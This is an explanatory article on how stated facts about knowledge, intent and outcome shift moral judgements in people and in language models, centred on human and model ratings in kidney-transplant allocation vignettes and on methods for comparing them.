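# How the information in a scenario changes language models' moral judgements

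## Moral vignettes, and how people weigh knowledge and intent

A moral vignette is a short written scenario that someone reads before judging a person in it. Psychologists usually write several versions of a vignette that differ in only one stated fact, such as whether a driver knew that the brakes were failing. If readers of one version blame the driver more than readers of the other, the stated fact is the likely reason. Decades of these experiments have shown in fair detail how people weigh what a person knew, what the person wanted and what happened.

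Researchers now put similar stories to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's verdict on a single story is not very informative, since the training text may have contained that story or many like it. Researchers can learn more by changing one fact and comparing how the model's verdict shifts with how people's verdicts shifted in the human experiments. A harder question is whether a model has stable values, meaning a consistent way of turning relevant facts into judgements that survives changes of wording and carries over to new cases, or whether its judgements mostly depend on how the prompt is phrased.

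### One story, eight versions

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, asked people about Jenny, who has to weld metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied three facts, each with two options, to make eight versions of the story. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either thinks that heat will travel down the metal and burn her partner, or thinks that the weld won't injure anyone. Her partner's hand is either burned or unharmed because the partner happens to let go.

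Cushman kept the first two facts separate, though most people would combine them by asking whether Jenny acted intentionally. One reason was that philosophers disagree about what "intentional" requires. Another was that moral opinion affects how people use the word. They call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is bad than when it is good, a tendency known as the side-effect effect.

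The experimenter then has to decide how many conditions each participant sees. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one. The pilot for *Which Matters More*, a study of blame and praise, used this design, randomly assigning 217 people to one of four groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions. Someone who reads about Jenny twice, once with malice and once without, can see which fact the experimenter is interested in, and may exaggerate the difference or understate it to be consistent. The between-subjects design avoids this but needs more people, and a rating of 4 may mean different things to different groups.

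Cushman combined the two. The study used eight story settings (a sculpture class, a carnival, a dentist's office and so on), each in eight versions, for a total of 64 scenarios. Every participant read eight scenarios, one from each setting and one of each version, and answered the same type of question about all of them, for example "How wrong was Jenny's behavior?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). With 160 people assigned to each question, each scenario received about 20 ratings per question.

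Much of the work in writing vignettes is keeping other facts from changing along with the one being tested. The 64 stories in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* all involve a physical injury caused by something the agent does, not something the agent fails to do. The agent never profits from the harm. Agent and victim are of the same gender, and their names are about equally common in Belgium, where the stories come from. Sentence order also needs care, because the study found that people's judgements depended partly on which information came last, a recency effect. Order should not affect a moral verdict, so human judgements are not a perfectly steady benchmark either.

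### Wrongness, blame and the other ratings

Cushman asked four separate groups one question each. Two groups judged the act, one rating how wrong it was and the other where it fell between "permissible" and "forbidden". The remaining two judged how much blame or punishment the agent deserved. For each question, Cushman then calculated how much of the variation between versions of the same story each fact explained.

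| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every question. The outcome had little effect on judgements of wrongness or permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in judgements of blame and punishment. These shares of variation depend on the stories as well as the readers, so the outcome might well matter more in stories about deaths instead of burned hands.

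The split fits a familiar puzzle that philosophers call moral luck. Cushman describes two men who drive home drunk and lose control on slick roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter kills a girl who is playing in the snow. The two seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. In an example from Young (2011), Grace means no harm when she puts white powder in a friend's coffee, but people usually judge her more harshly if the powder turns out to be poison.

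Cushman proposes that people judge through two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it; in the other, they start from an action and consider the mental state behind it. Judgements of wrongness depend almost entirely on the second, while blame and punishment depend on both. A further experiment tested this. Jenny's partner again lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. People blamed and punished would-be attackers less when the harm came about independently than when there was no harm at all, even though their malice was the same. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame, against 22% for the outcome in the earlier experiment; for wrongness the figures were 6% and 3%. On Cushman's reading, an actual injury makes people look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less when they find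 that she didn't cause it.

Other data suggest a less sharp distinction between the questions. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, people rated permissibility, with higher numbers meaning more permissible. Harmless acts averaged 5.86 and accidental harms 3.48, so a bad outcome lowered an innocent agent's rating by more than two points, whereas outcomes barely affected answers to this question in Cushman's stories. Failed attempts averaged 2.32 and successful harms 1.29. It seems safest to treat the claim that wrongness depends on the agent's mental state, while blame also depends on the outcome, as a tendency whose strength varies with the materials.

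Studies of language models often ask about responsibility, fault or fairness instead. A responsibility question asks whether a behaviour or an outcome is attributable to the agent. A fault question asks whether a bad outcome is the agent's own fault, which is closer to blame. Fairness usually concerns somebody else's decision, such as a doctor's choice between two patients. A reader can consistently give different answers to these questions. For example, a smoker may be fully responsible for smoking but not at fault for a disease that nobody had connected with tobacco. In a study of kidney transplants, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues found that a patient's knowledge of the risk affected ratings of fault but not ratings of fairness or of responsibility for the behaviour (in Davies, De Marco and colleagues, *Responsibility and Healthcare*, 2024).

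### Why people blame accidents at all

The simplest version of the design has four conditions: a harmless act, an accidental harm, a failed attempt and a deliberate harm. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, gave 24 stories of this kind to 15 adults in a brain scanner and asked how much moral blame the agent deserved, from 1 (none) to 4 (a lot). Harmless acts averaged 1.5, accidents 2.1, failed attempts 2.9 and deliberate harms 3.7.

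A guilty belief added 1.6 points of blame when harm occurred and 1.4 when it didn't. The harm itself added 0.8 points for a guilty agent and 0.6 for an innocent one. Participants therefore blamed failed attempts to harm more than accidental harm. There were fifteen participants, all between 18 and 22, so the order of the four means is more reliable than their exact values. Participants with more activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region that responds when people think about other people's thoughts, blamed accidental harm less.

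Still, people blame the agent more for the accident than for the harmless act, and Cushman's causal process is only one possible reason. Readers may also infer from the bad result that the agent was negligent.

Stafford (2015), in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, summarises the account in *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) as a sequence in which the observer detects a bad event, decides whether an agent caused it, and then considers intentionality, obligation and capacity. In an earlier chapter, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explain how the later steps depend on intent. If the agent acted intentionally, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blame is slight if they justify the act and heavy if they do not. If the agent acted unintentionally, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event, and then whether the agent could have.

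Grace's coffee illustrates the fork. She did not mean to poison anyone, so her blame depends not on her reasons for adding the "sugar" but on whether she should have checked the powder and whether she could have. She gets little blame if it came from a sealed packet marked "sugar", and a good deal more if it came from an unmarked jar in a laboratory, even though her belief and the outcome are the same. If a vignette includes only "she did not know", readers will have to fill in whether she should and could have checked, and they may do so differently from one another and from a language model.

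Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mental states*, a review of the field, that negligence explains a good part, but not all, of the blame for accidents. They cite Kneer and Machery, who found that observers infer more carelessness when the harm is severe. Severe harms also drew heavier penalties after the researchers controlled for perceived carelessness. The direct effect of outcome appears strongest for punishment. So a model that gives accidents no extra blame might differ from people either by not inferring carelessness or by inferring it but giving the outcome itself no weight.

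Criminal law has a finer scale for the same distinctions. Chan and colleagues set out the levels in the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes. A person who causes a death knowingly was aware that the act would kill. A reckless person did not know that, but knew that the risk was high. A negligent person was unaware of the risk, although a reasonable person would have known of it. The level below negligence covers a person who had no access to the information, where a reasonable person in the same position could not have done better. Chan and colleagues illustrate the differences with someone who eats peanuts knowing of their own allergy, knowing only that such allergies are common, or having no idea that anyone could have one.

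As Kupfer and colleagues note, punishment broadly follows this ladder, with intentional wrongdoing punished most and accidents usually exempt. The law also departs from it in places. An English court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, which makes the learner's actual state of mind irrelevant. Many jurisdictions once excused a dog's owner for its first bite, reasoning that the owner could not have known it would bite, but now hold owners liable from the first bite. Rules like this last one, known as strict liability, tend to appear where an activity is dangerous or a mental state is hard to prove.

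Kupfer and colleagues see similar variation among people. Adults under mental load judge accidents more harshly, even when they can report that the harm was accidental. In a comparison of ten communities, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to mental states than people in eight small-scale societies. Anyone claiming that a model weighs intent more than humans do therefore needs to specify which group of people it was compared with.

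### A language model as a survey participant

Researchers who run a vignette experiment on a language model must decide what counts as one participant. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the older Llama 3.3, on stories about patients competing for scarce treatment. They treated one continuous conversation as one person. Within it, the model had access to its earlier answers, much as someone filling in a questionnaire does. They repeated this ten times for every condition, clearing the history each time. When they instead asked each question on its own, the results were much the same.

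The sessions can differ because a model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. When it is near zero, the model almost always produces the most likely word, and ten sessions come out nearly identical. At 1, the value Hosseini and colleagues used, the model draws from its probabilities without adjusting them. The researchers asked for answers in JSON, a machine-readable format with a labelled slot for each question, and the model had to fill each slot with a phrase from the scale, such as "somewhat agree". This makes thousands of answers easy to score, but it rules out answers like "that depends on whether she read the label", which a free-text reply might have contained.

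The models' answers varied little, even at temperature 1. For each question within a condition, Hosseini and colleagues measured how often a model gave its most common answer. The median across models was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Random choice would give 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point one.

Ten sessions with one model are ten draws from one set of probabilities, so they can't be analysed like answers from ten people. If ten strangers all choose "agree", each has reached that view separately, and their agreement is evidence about the population they belong to. More sessions with one model give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that prompt, but no evidence about other models or other wordings. An analyst who treats sessions as separate people can make a trivial difference look highly statistically significant by running more of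 them.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for answers that come in clusters. If each cluster holds *m* answers and the correlation between answers in the same cluster is *ρ*, then *n* answers carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models and ran seven of them both with and without reasoning mode, a setting in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. This gave them 19 configurations and, with ten sessions for each, 190 answers per condition. If *ρ* were 0.9 (an assumed figure), those 190 answers would carry about as much information as 190 / 9.1, or about 21, independent ones. The researchers accordingly made their claims about configurations and checked any session-by-session test against the configuration-level results. Even 19 is probably too high a count of independent participants,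 because seven models appear twice and several come from the same company.

### The condition shift

A study of this kind should compare condition shifts. A condition shift is the mean rating in one version of a story minus the mean rating in another. In the data from Young and Saxe, the shift from accidental to deliberate harm is 3.7 − 2.1 = 1.6 points. Researchers can calculate the same difference for a model and compare it with the human one, provided that the people and the model answered the same question on the same scale.

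Many comparisons instead report a correlation, which can be high even when the shifts differ. Here are some invented blame ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Case | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | 6 | 7 |
| Accidental harm | 3 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 5 | 6 |
| Harmless act | 1 | 1 |

The two columns are similar overall, with a correlation of about 0.93 and the same average of 3.75, but people and the model weigh intent and harm differently. When someone gets hurt, bad intent adds 6 − 3 = 3 points of blame in people's ratings and 7 − 1 = 6 points in the model's. When there is no bad intent, people blame an accident 2 points more than a harmless act, while the model blames both equally. Anyone who relied on this model to judge a careless driver would get an answer that most of the human raters reject.

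Correlation misses this because it is high whenever ratings have roughly the right order and relative spacing, regardless of the size of the differences between them. Four cases ranging from harmless to malicious are easy to put in order. Ratings of 4, 2.5, 3.5 and 1.5 would correlate perfectly with the human column, even though every difference between them is half the human one.

The shift also has weaknesses. The invented model's ratings of 1 and 7 are the ends of the scale, so its true shift could be larger than the measured one. A shift that differs from the human one is not necessarily a mistake. The model judges blame much as Cushman's participants judged wrongness, giving heavy weight to the agent's mental state and hardly any to the outcome. It may reject moral luck, as some philosophers do, or it may answer every moral question as if it were about wrongness. Blame ratings alone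 cannot distinguish these explanations, but asking about blame, wrongness and punishment in turn might.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, found the same problem in real models. They took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from people, and tested models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Newer models agreed with people more often. When the researchers sorted answers to the moral stories into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", GPT-4 matched people on 41.9% of the stories, compared with 26.6% for the largest GPT-2. They then estimated how far each factor, such as whether a harm was avoidable, moved the answers on average, which is effectively a condition shift pooled over many stories. The models weighed the factors quite differently from people. These models are now several generations old, and the particular differences may well have gone,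 but a rising agreement score would hide new ones just as easily.

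## A patient who did not know the risk: blame in the kidney study

People hold a smoker responsible for smoking whether or not the smoker knew it could damage the kidneys, but language models rate the smoker as much less responsible if the smoker had no easy way of finding out. These findings come from a set of stories about kidney transplants, which one team of researchers gave to 445 people and another gave to 12 models in 2026. The difference between people and models is large, but the two experiments differed slightly, which may account for some of it.

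### Three versions of the same patient

For *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) recruited 520 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read three stories, one each about heavy drinking, drug abuse and smoking. In every story, two patients need a kidney, but only one is available. Patient B has engaged in the habit, and Patient A never has.

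In every story, Patient B gave up the habit after the diagnosis. The doctor thinks a relapse is unlikely and expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. Chan and colleagues included these details so that participants would judge the past instead of guessing who would do better with a new kidney.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three information conditions. In the knowledge condition, both patients knew that the habit could cause kidney failure when they chose whether to take it up. In the access condition, neither knew, but the information was easy to find and common knowledge where they lived. In the no-access condition, neither knew or could easily have found out, and most of their neighbours were also unaware. In every condition, Patient A was as well informed as Patient B but did not have the habit.

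Participants chose whether to give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide at random. They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These included that Patient B was responsible for the habit, that Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that if Patient A gets the kidney because of Patient B's habit, it is Patient B's own fault. Chan and colleagues used "fault" in the last of these because they doubted that everyone would understand what it means to be responsible for not receiving a kidney.

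The study excluded 75 participants who failed at least one of three attention checks, leaving 149 people in the knowledge group, 151 in the access group and 145 in the no-access group. One check was a question about whether the patients had known about the risk, so everyone who remained had taken in that fact. None of the checks covered how easy the information was to find, so some people in the access and no-access groups may have overlooked the only detail that distinguished their stories.

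Hosseini and colleagues adapted the stories for language models in August 2026. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations, with ten sessions per condition. The models ranged from Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, all released in April 2026.

They also wrote three new versions in which both patients had been misled into believing that the habit does not create a risk of kidney failure. Depending on the version, the false information came from an unspecified third party, another person or an AI agent. Chan and colleagues' participants never saw these versions, so there are no human ratings to compare with the models' answers.

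### How far the ratings moved

| Patient B is | Rated by | Knowledge | Access | No-access | Shift from knowledge to no-access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| responsible for the habit | People | 5.95 | 5.96 | 5.93 | 0.0 |
| responsible for the habit | Models | 6.38 | 5.9 | 3.87 | −2.5 |
| responsible for the disease | People | 5.39 | 5.15 | 4.98 | −0.4 |
| responsible for the disease | Models | 5.07 | 4.5 | 2.08 | −3.0 |
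| at fault for not getting the kidney | People | 5.17 | 4.77 | 4.57 | −0.6 |
| at fault for not getting the kidney | Models | 3.82 | 3.4 | 1.45 | −2.4 |

The human figures are averages over the three habits, calculated from Chan and colleagues' table. Their text gives 5.13 for fault in the knowledge condition, slightly below the 5.17 that the table implies. Hosseini and colleagues give the models' ratings for the knowledge and no-access conditions and the average over all three conditions, so the access rating can be worked out from these. For responsibility for the habit, the average is 5.38, so the access rating is 3 × 5.38 − 6.38 − 3.87, or about 5.9.

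The models are stricter than people with a patient who knew the risk, and far more lenient with one who had no easy way of knowing. These differences partly cancel out in the average ratings of responsibility for the habit, which are 5.4 for models and 5.9 for people. In the no-access condition, the models' average answer is just below neutral on whether Patient B was responsible for the habit, and "disagree" on whether Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure. People still lean towards agreeing with all three statements. The models' fault rating of 1.45 is so close to the bottom of the scale that the shift of 2.4 points may understate the change.

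Hosseini and colleagues found that nearly every configuration reacted more strongly than people on every question, so the averages do not depend on a few unusual models. They report the same pattern in versions about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement, though they had no human ratings for those.

### Who has an excuse for not knowing

When the patient doesn't know the risk, fault ratings fall by about 0.4 points among both people and models. When the information is also hard to get, they fall by another 0.2 points among people and another 2.0 among models. Nearly all of the difference between people and models therefore comes from cases where the patient could not easily have found out.

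Chan and colleagues found that fault ratings in the knowledge group differed reliably from those in each of the other groups. The access and no-access groups did not differ reliably from each other. When people judge fault, they seem to care mainly about whether the patient actually knew the risk. Their decisions about the kidney follow a different pattern.

| Who gets the kidney | Knowledge | Access | No-access |
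|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, without the habit | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Decide at random | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| Patient B, with the habit | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Here people treat a patient who could easily have found out about the risk much like one who knew. They give a better chance only to the patient who had no easy access to that information. Models make the same distinction when they rate responsibility and fault.

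Chan and colleagues suggest that, for a decision about somebody's life, people may rely on the fact that is easier to verify. It is often harder to establish what a patient knew about a risk years ago than whether the information was available. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the participants were told what the patients knew and did not need to verify it. They may have been applying a rule of thumb from real life, or they may have thought that someone who should have known has no excuse, as in the law of negligence.

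The human pattern is also less clear than the top row of the table suggests. The share of people who decided at random rose steadily across the three groups, with the access group in the middle. The access group matched the knowledge group on Patient A mostly because fewer of its members gave the kidney to Patient B, an odd choice in either condition.

Models chose Patient A in 24.2% of cases in the knowledge condition and 7.5% in the no-access condition. That share fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for people. Models started from a much lower level than people because most models prefer to decide at random whatever the patient knew. Of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, five chose Patient A at most 5% of the time either way. Much of the fall probably comes from the remaining configurations, so the fall is weaker evidence about models in general than the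 ratings are.

Hosseini and colleagues give inconsistent figures for configurations without reasoning. The fall is from 37.4% to 12.6% in the main text and from 30.6% to 10.3% in the appendix. Both are falls of about two thirds, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

Models rated misled patients almost the same as patients without access. Ratings in the misled conditions were within about 0.2 points of those in the no-access conditions, but differed from those in the knowledge conditions by one to three points. The source of the false reassurance changed ratings by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues point out that bad advice from an AI agent excused patients about as much as bad advice from a person.

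Most of these ratings fit a simple rule that ignorance excuses people unless they could easily have learned the truth. But the misled versions leave out who misled the patient and how easy it was to check, and a careful judge might want to know both. Patients have a good reason to stop worrying about smoking if a doctor reassures them, but not if a stranger does. The models gave patients nearly the full excuse without either detail, so if they do follow this rule, they apply it generously.

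### What the human study actually found

Hosseini and colleagues write in their appendix that the original study reported no significant differences between conditions in people's answers. This is correct for responsibility for the habit and for fairness, but not for fault. Chan and colleagues compared the three groups' fault ratings with a rank-based Kruskal–Wallis test and found a significant difference (*p* below 0.001). After they corrected for multiple comparisons, the knowledge group still differed from the access group (*p* = 0.04) and from the no-access group (*p* below 0.01).

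The difference in fault also remained after controlling for two of the raters' background beliefs: how much control people have over such habits and how widely the raters' own community knows the risks. With these held constant, the no-access group rated fault 0.57 points lower than the knowledge group. This effect of knowledge is modest, but it is about as large as the 0.51-point fall in fault that went with a one-point drop on the five-point control scale, a noticeable difference of opinion about whether smokers can help it.

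Chan and colleagues do not report a test comparing the groups on responsibility for the disease. Their means and standard deviations imply that the drop of 0.4 points is at least 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably also real. People therefore seem to give some weight to what the patient knew when asked about the disease or the loss of the kidney, but ignore it when asked about the habit itself.

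They also report a significant effect on allocation: people in the no-access group were less likely to choose Patient A (*p* below 0.001). This result is less secure than the one for fault. The estimate is −0.39 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.14, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.005. More importantly, that standard error is roughly what 1,335 independent decisions would give, but 445 people made three decisions each, so the decisions may not be independent.

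Someone who gives the kidney to Patient A in the smoking story will probably do the same in the drinking story. Suppose the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.8. Correcting for clustered answers would then reduce the 1,335 decisions to the equivalent of about 513 independent ones and raise the standard error to about 0.23. The estimate would be 1.7 standard errors from zero, a little short of the usual threshold of about 2. People may well consider access when they allocate kidneys, but this experiment alone doesn't firmly establish that they do.

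Chan and colleagues also argue that access affects allocation because people see the patient without access as less at fault and are then more willing to give that patient a chance. For this analysis they merged the knowledge and access groups and compared them with the no-access group, finding a difference in fault of 0.40 points. The difference between the access and no-access groups alone is 0.20, so a good part of the apparent effect of access on fault comes from participants who read that the patient knew the risk. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that participants might also have first chosen who gets the kidney and then found fault to justify the choice.

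### Does the design explain the gap?

Each person in the human study saw one information condition. In the main run with models, a single conversation included all six conditions for all three habits, making 18 stories with five questions each. A model could therefore compare a smoker who knew the risk with one who didn't, as participants can in a within-subjects design. Hosseini and colleagues describe the human study as within-subjects, but only the first of Chan and colleagues' two experiments was.

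That earlier experiment is a useful comparison because its design does match. Chan and colleagues asked 188 people about a Patient B who either stopped or continued the habit after the diagnosis, and showed each person both versions. Hosseini and colleagues also gave models both versions in one conversation. On a five-point scale, people rated the patient who stopped 0.08 points less responsible for the habit than the one who continued, and models rated the patient 0.11 points less responsible. The difference was 0.33 points for people and 0.46 for models on responsibility for the disease, and 0.79 for people and 0.89 for models on responsibility for not getting the transplant.

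The models' shifts were similar to people's when both could compare the versions, but their shift in fault was about four times the human one when only the models could. This is only suggestive evidence that the comparison made the difference, because the two experiments also differed in which facts they varied. Models might agree with people about giving up a habit but disagree with them about ignorance.

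A better test is to ask models each question separately, as Hosseini and colleagues did for all 19 configurations. Each prompt contained the full story but no earlier stories, questions or answers. The share of random allocations fell from 83% to 64%, and the shares for Patient A and Patient B both rose. Random allocation was still the most common choice, but the earlier stories and answers had evidently made models more inclined to decide at random.

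Hosseini and colleagues state that models still gave much lower responsibility ratings when the patient did not know the risk. But they do not break down the separate-question ratings by information condition, so readers cannot calculate the size of this shift from the published figures. They report that the four ratings changed by 0.56 points in absolute terms, and by −0.04 points on average once rises and falls cancelled out. They take the small average to mean that the long conversations did not systematically raise or lower the scores.

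The shift could be smaller even if the average change is near zero. Suppose that asking separately lowered the rating for a patient who knew from 6.4 to 5.9, and raised the rating for a patient without access from 3.9 to 4.4. The average rating would stay the same, but the shift would fall from 2.5 points to 1.5. We would expect this pattern if seeing all the versions together exaggerates the contrast between them. The researchers already have the data to check for it.

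The models would probably still be more sensitive than people in such a check, at least when rating responsibility for the habit. People's ratings of that responsibility did not change at all, so even half of the models' shift would be a clear difference. The size of the difference in fault ratings is less certain. People's ratings might well have shifted by more than 0.6 points if the participants had seen all three conditions, and the models' ratings might have shifted by less than 2.4 points if they had seen only one.

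### Why would ignorance reduce responsibility for smoking?

The shift in responsibility for the habit is the strangest of the three. Not knowing the risk might make Patient B less at fault for losing the kidney, but Patient B still chose to smoke.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models give more weight than people do to informed consent, the principle in medical ethics that patients' agreement to a treatment counts only if they understand what it involves. By analogy, a decision to smoke would be fully the smoker's own only if the smoker knew the risks, which would explain why ignorance affects even the rating for smoking. This explanation does not fit the access condition very well. A principle that requires actual understanding should also excuse a patient who could have looked up the risk but never did, yet the models' rating fell by only 0.5 points in the access condition, and by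 another 2.0 in the no-access condition.

The philosopher Dana Nelkin discusses this distinction in a chapter on informed consent in the volume edited by Davies and colleagues. Nelkin notes that philosophers disagree about whether informed consent requires people to take in the information or only requires that it be available to them. Nelkin argues that consent and moral responsibility both depend on whether a person had a good enough opportunity to act for good reasons. On some versions of this view, ignorant people are responsible if they could and should have known better. Nelkin and Sam Rickless defend a stricter version, in which people are responsible for an outcome only if they once had the chance to do something that they reasonably believed would make that outcome much less likely.

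The models' ratings fit "could and should have known" better than either of the stricter standards. On Nelkin and Rickless's view, a patient with easy access to the information would be to blame only if they had some earlier reason to think there was something worth looking up, and the story doesn't give one. If models apply the less strict standard, they are using an ordinary idea of negligence, which they need not have learned from medical ethics.

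Another possibility is that models exaggerate the effect of whatever an experimenter varies. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 154 published psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects that had been significant in people, but its effects were on average 1.43 times as large. Where people had shown no significant effect, GPT-4 showed one 71.6% of the time. The researchers later extended the study to 156 experiments and three models. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites both versions as evidence that models often produce larger effects than people.

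The kidney study looks like a case of this, since a fact that made no difference to people's ratings of the habit changed the models' ratings by 2.5 points. But the comparison needs care because Cui and colleagues measured effects as correlations, which grow when answers within a group vary less, even if the group averages stay equally far apart. Models' answers vary much less than people's. GPT-4 also gave one and a half times as many responses as the original studies had participants, which makes it easier for a small effect to reach significance. Neither the lower variation nor the larger sample can explain a large shift measured in scale points. The 19 configurations did not exaggerate every effect, though, since their response to a patient who gave up the habit was close to the human one.

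Models may also understand the word "responsible" differently. People seem to take "responsible for their own smoking" as a question about whether smoking was up to the patient. In the human data, only participants' beliefs about how much control people have over such habits reliably predicted this rating, which rose by 0.57 for each extra point on the control scale. Models may take it as a question about blame, which would naturally depend on whether the patient knew the risk. The ratings for all three statements shifted by similar amounts (2.5, 3.0 and 2.4 points), which gives this explanation slight support because a single judgement of blame could have affected them all. However, models distinguished between the questions when the patient gave up the habit, so they do not always treat responsibility as blame.

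People's indifference also needs explaining. Hosseini and colleagues cite Cushman for the view that people often rely on intuition instead of reasoning about what an agent knew. But in Cushman's own stories about people injuring others, the agent's belief influenced judgements of both wrongness and blame more than anything else did. People can take account of ignorance, so something about the kidney stories must have made them less willing to do so.

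One possible explanation is the study's choice of habits. Smoking, heavy drinking and drug abuse all have bad reputations, and people may hold them against a patient whatever the patient knew about kidneys. Björk, Lynøe and Juth (2015), in *Are smokers less deserving of expensive treatment?*, found this attitude in comments from people asked about a smoker with lung cancer. These respondents described smoking as a personal choice whose consequences the smoker should bear. Among the general public, smokers were even less inclined than non-smokers to offer the patient treatment.

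People may also have assumed that Patient B knew smoking was dangerous. The stories state only that the patient didn't know about kidney failure, so the patient could still have heard of lung cancer. Chan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study. A participant who assumes the patient knew what most people know about smoking will see an adult who took it up despite the danger, and ignorance of one more danger will hardly matter. But a model may infer from the no-access version, in which the whole community is unaware, that the patient knew of no health risk at all.

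Adding the sentence "Both patients knew that smoking causes lung cancer" would help to separate these explanations. If models then rated responsibility for smoking at about 6 in every condition, as people do, the disagreement would mostly be about what the story implies. If their ratings still fell by two points or more when the patient had not heard about the risk to the kidneys, the models would either disagree with people about responsibility or be overreacting to the words "did not know".

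## Ratings of fairness: who gets the kidney, and who gets which goods

Language models rate patients about as responsible for smoking or heavy drinking as people do, but they seldom use that responsibility to decide who gets a kidney. Hosseini and colleagues, who call this the judgement-consequence gap, found it in 2026 in the same 12 models that gave lower responsibility ratings to patients who had no easy way of knowing the risk.

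They used two kinds of story. In one, Patient A has already received the kidney because of Patient B's habit, and the reader rates how responsible Patient B is. In the other, the reader decides who gets the kidney and then rates whether it would be unfair for a doctor to base that decision on the habit.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient B is responsible for the habit (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
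| Patient B is responsible for the disease (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Patient B is responsible for not getting the kidney (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Deciding on the basis of the habit would be unfair (1 to 7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Most common decision | Patient A (67.6%) | At random (82.6%) |

The models' fairness ratings were consistent with their decisions. A person can think, without contradiction, that smokers are responsible for smoking and that hospitals should ignore whether a patient smokes. People's average rating was close to neutral, but individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so many participants must have had a clear opinion one way or the other. Chan and colleagues found that people thought it less unfair to consider a habit if they believed patients could control it.

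The models answered the fairness question after making the decision, in the same reply, so their ratings may partly justify the choice they had just made. Some models also differed from the average. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it chose Patient B, the one with the habit, in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

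Hosseini and colleagues also report that models are less willing to call missing out on the kidney Patient B's "fault" than to call Patient B "responsible" for it, while people are not. In the published averages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, models rate a patient who has given up the habit at 48 for responsibility and 32 for fault, but the fault average includes patients who had no easy way of knowing the risk. For patients who knew, the models' fault rating is 47, almost the same as for responsibility, while people's ratings rise from 54 for responsibility to about 70 for fault. The word "fault" may therefore make people harsher and have little effect on models, although the stories and the human participants also differed between the two experiments.

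### A patient who gives up the habit

When Patient B gives up the habit after the diagnosis, both people's and models' ratings of B's responsibility for the habit hardly change, while their ratings of B's responsibility for not getting the kidney fall the most.

This selective effect makes sense because giving up smoking cannot change the earlier years of smoking, but it does come before the doctor's decision. Chan and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis gives patients a new chance to stop, and that observers hold them responsible for what follows if they don't. They sorted the averaged answers of 182 people into "responsible", "neutral" and "not responsible". Of these people, 135 held the patient responsible for missing out on the kidney when the patient continued smoking, compared with 88 when the patient stopped.

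Chan and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this effect came directly from stopping, and that most of the rest came through a lower rating of responsibility for the disease. They report no significant change in that rating, whereas Hosseini and colleagues describe a substantial fall in the human data. The fall of 0.33 points is probably real, because it is more than three standard errors even if we cautiously assume that different people gave the two sets of ratings.

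In every story that asked for a decision, however, Patient B had already stopped smoking and had the same medical prospects as Patient A. The preference for a random choice has therefore been found only for patients who have quit. Models might well favour Patient A over someone who still smokes, particularly as their ratings are harsher in that case, but nobody has yet asked them to make that choice in this design.

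### Is it really a preference for equal chances?

A model that answers "decide randomly" may be favouring an equal chance for both patients, or only avoiding a choice between them. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the label mattered by giving the third option four different names. They tested five models, four of them both with and without reasoning mode.

| Name of the third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
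|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

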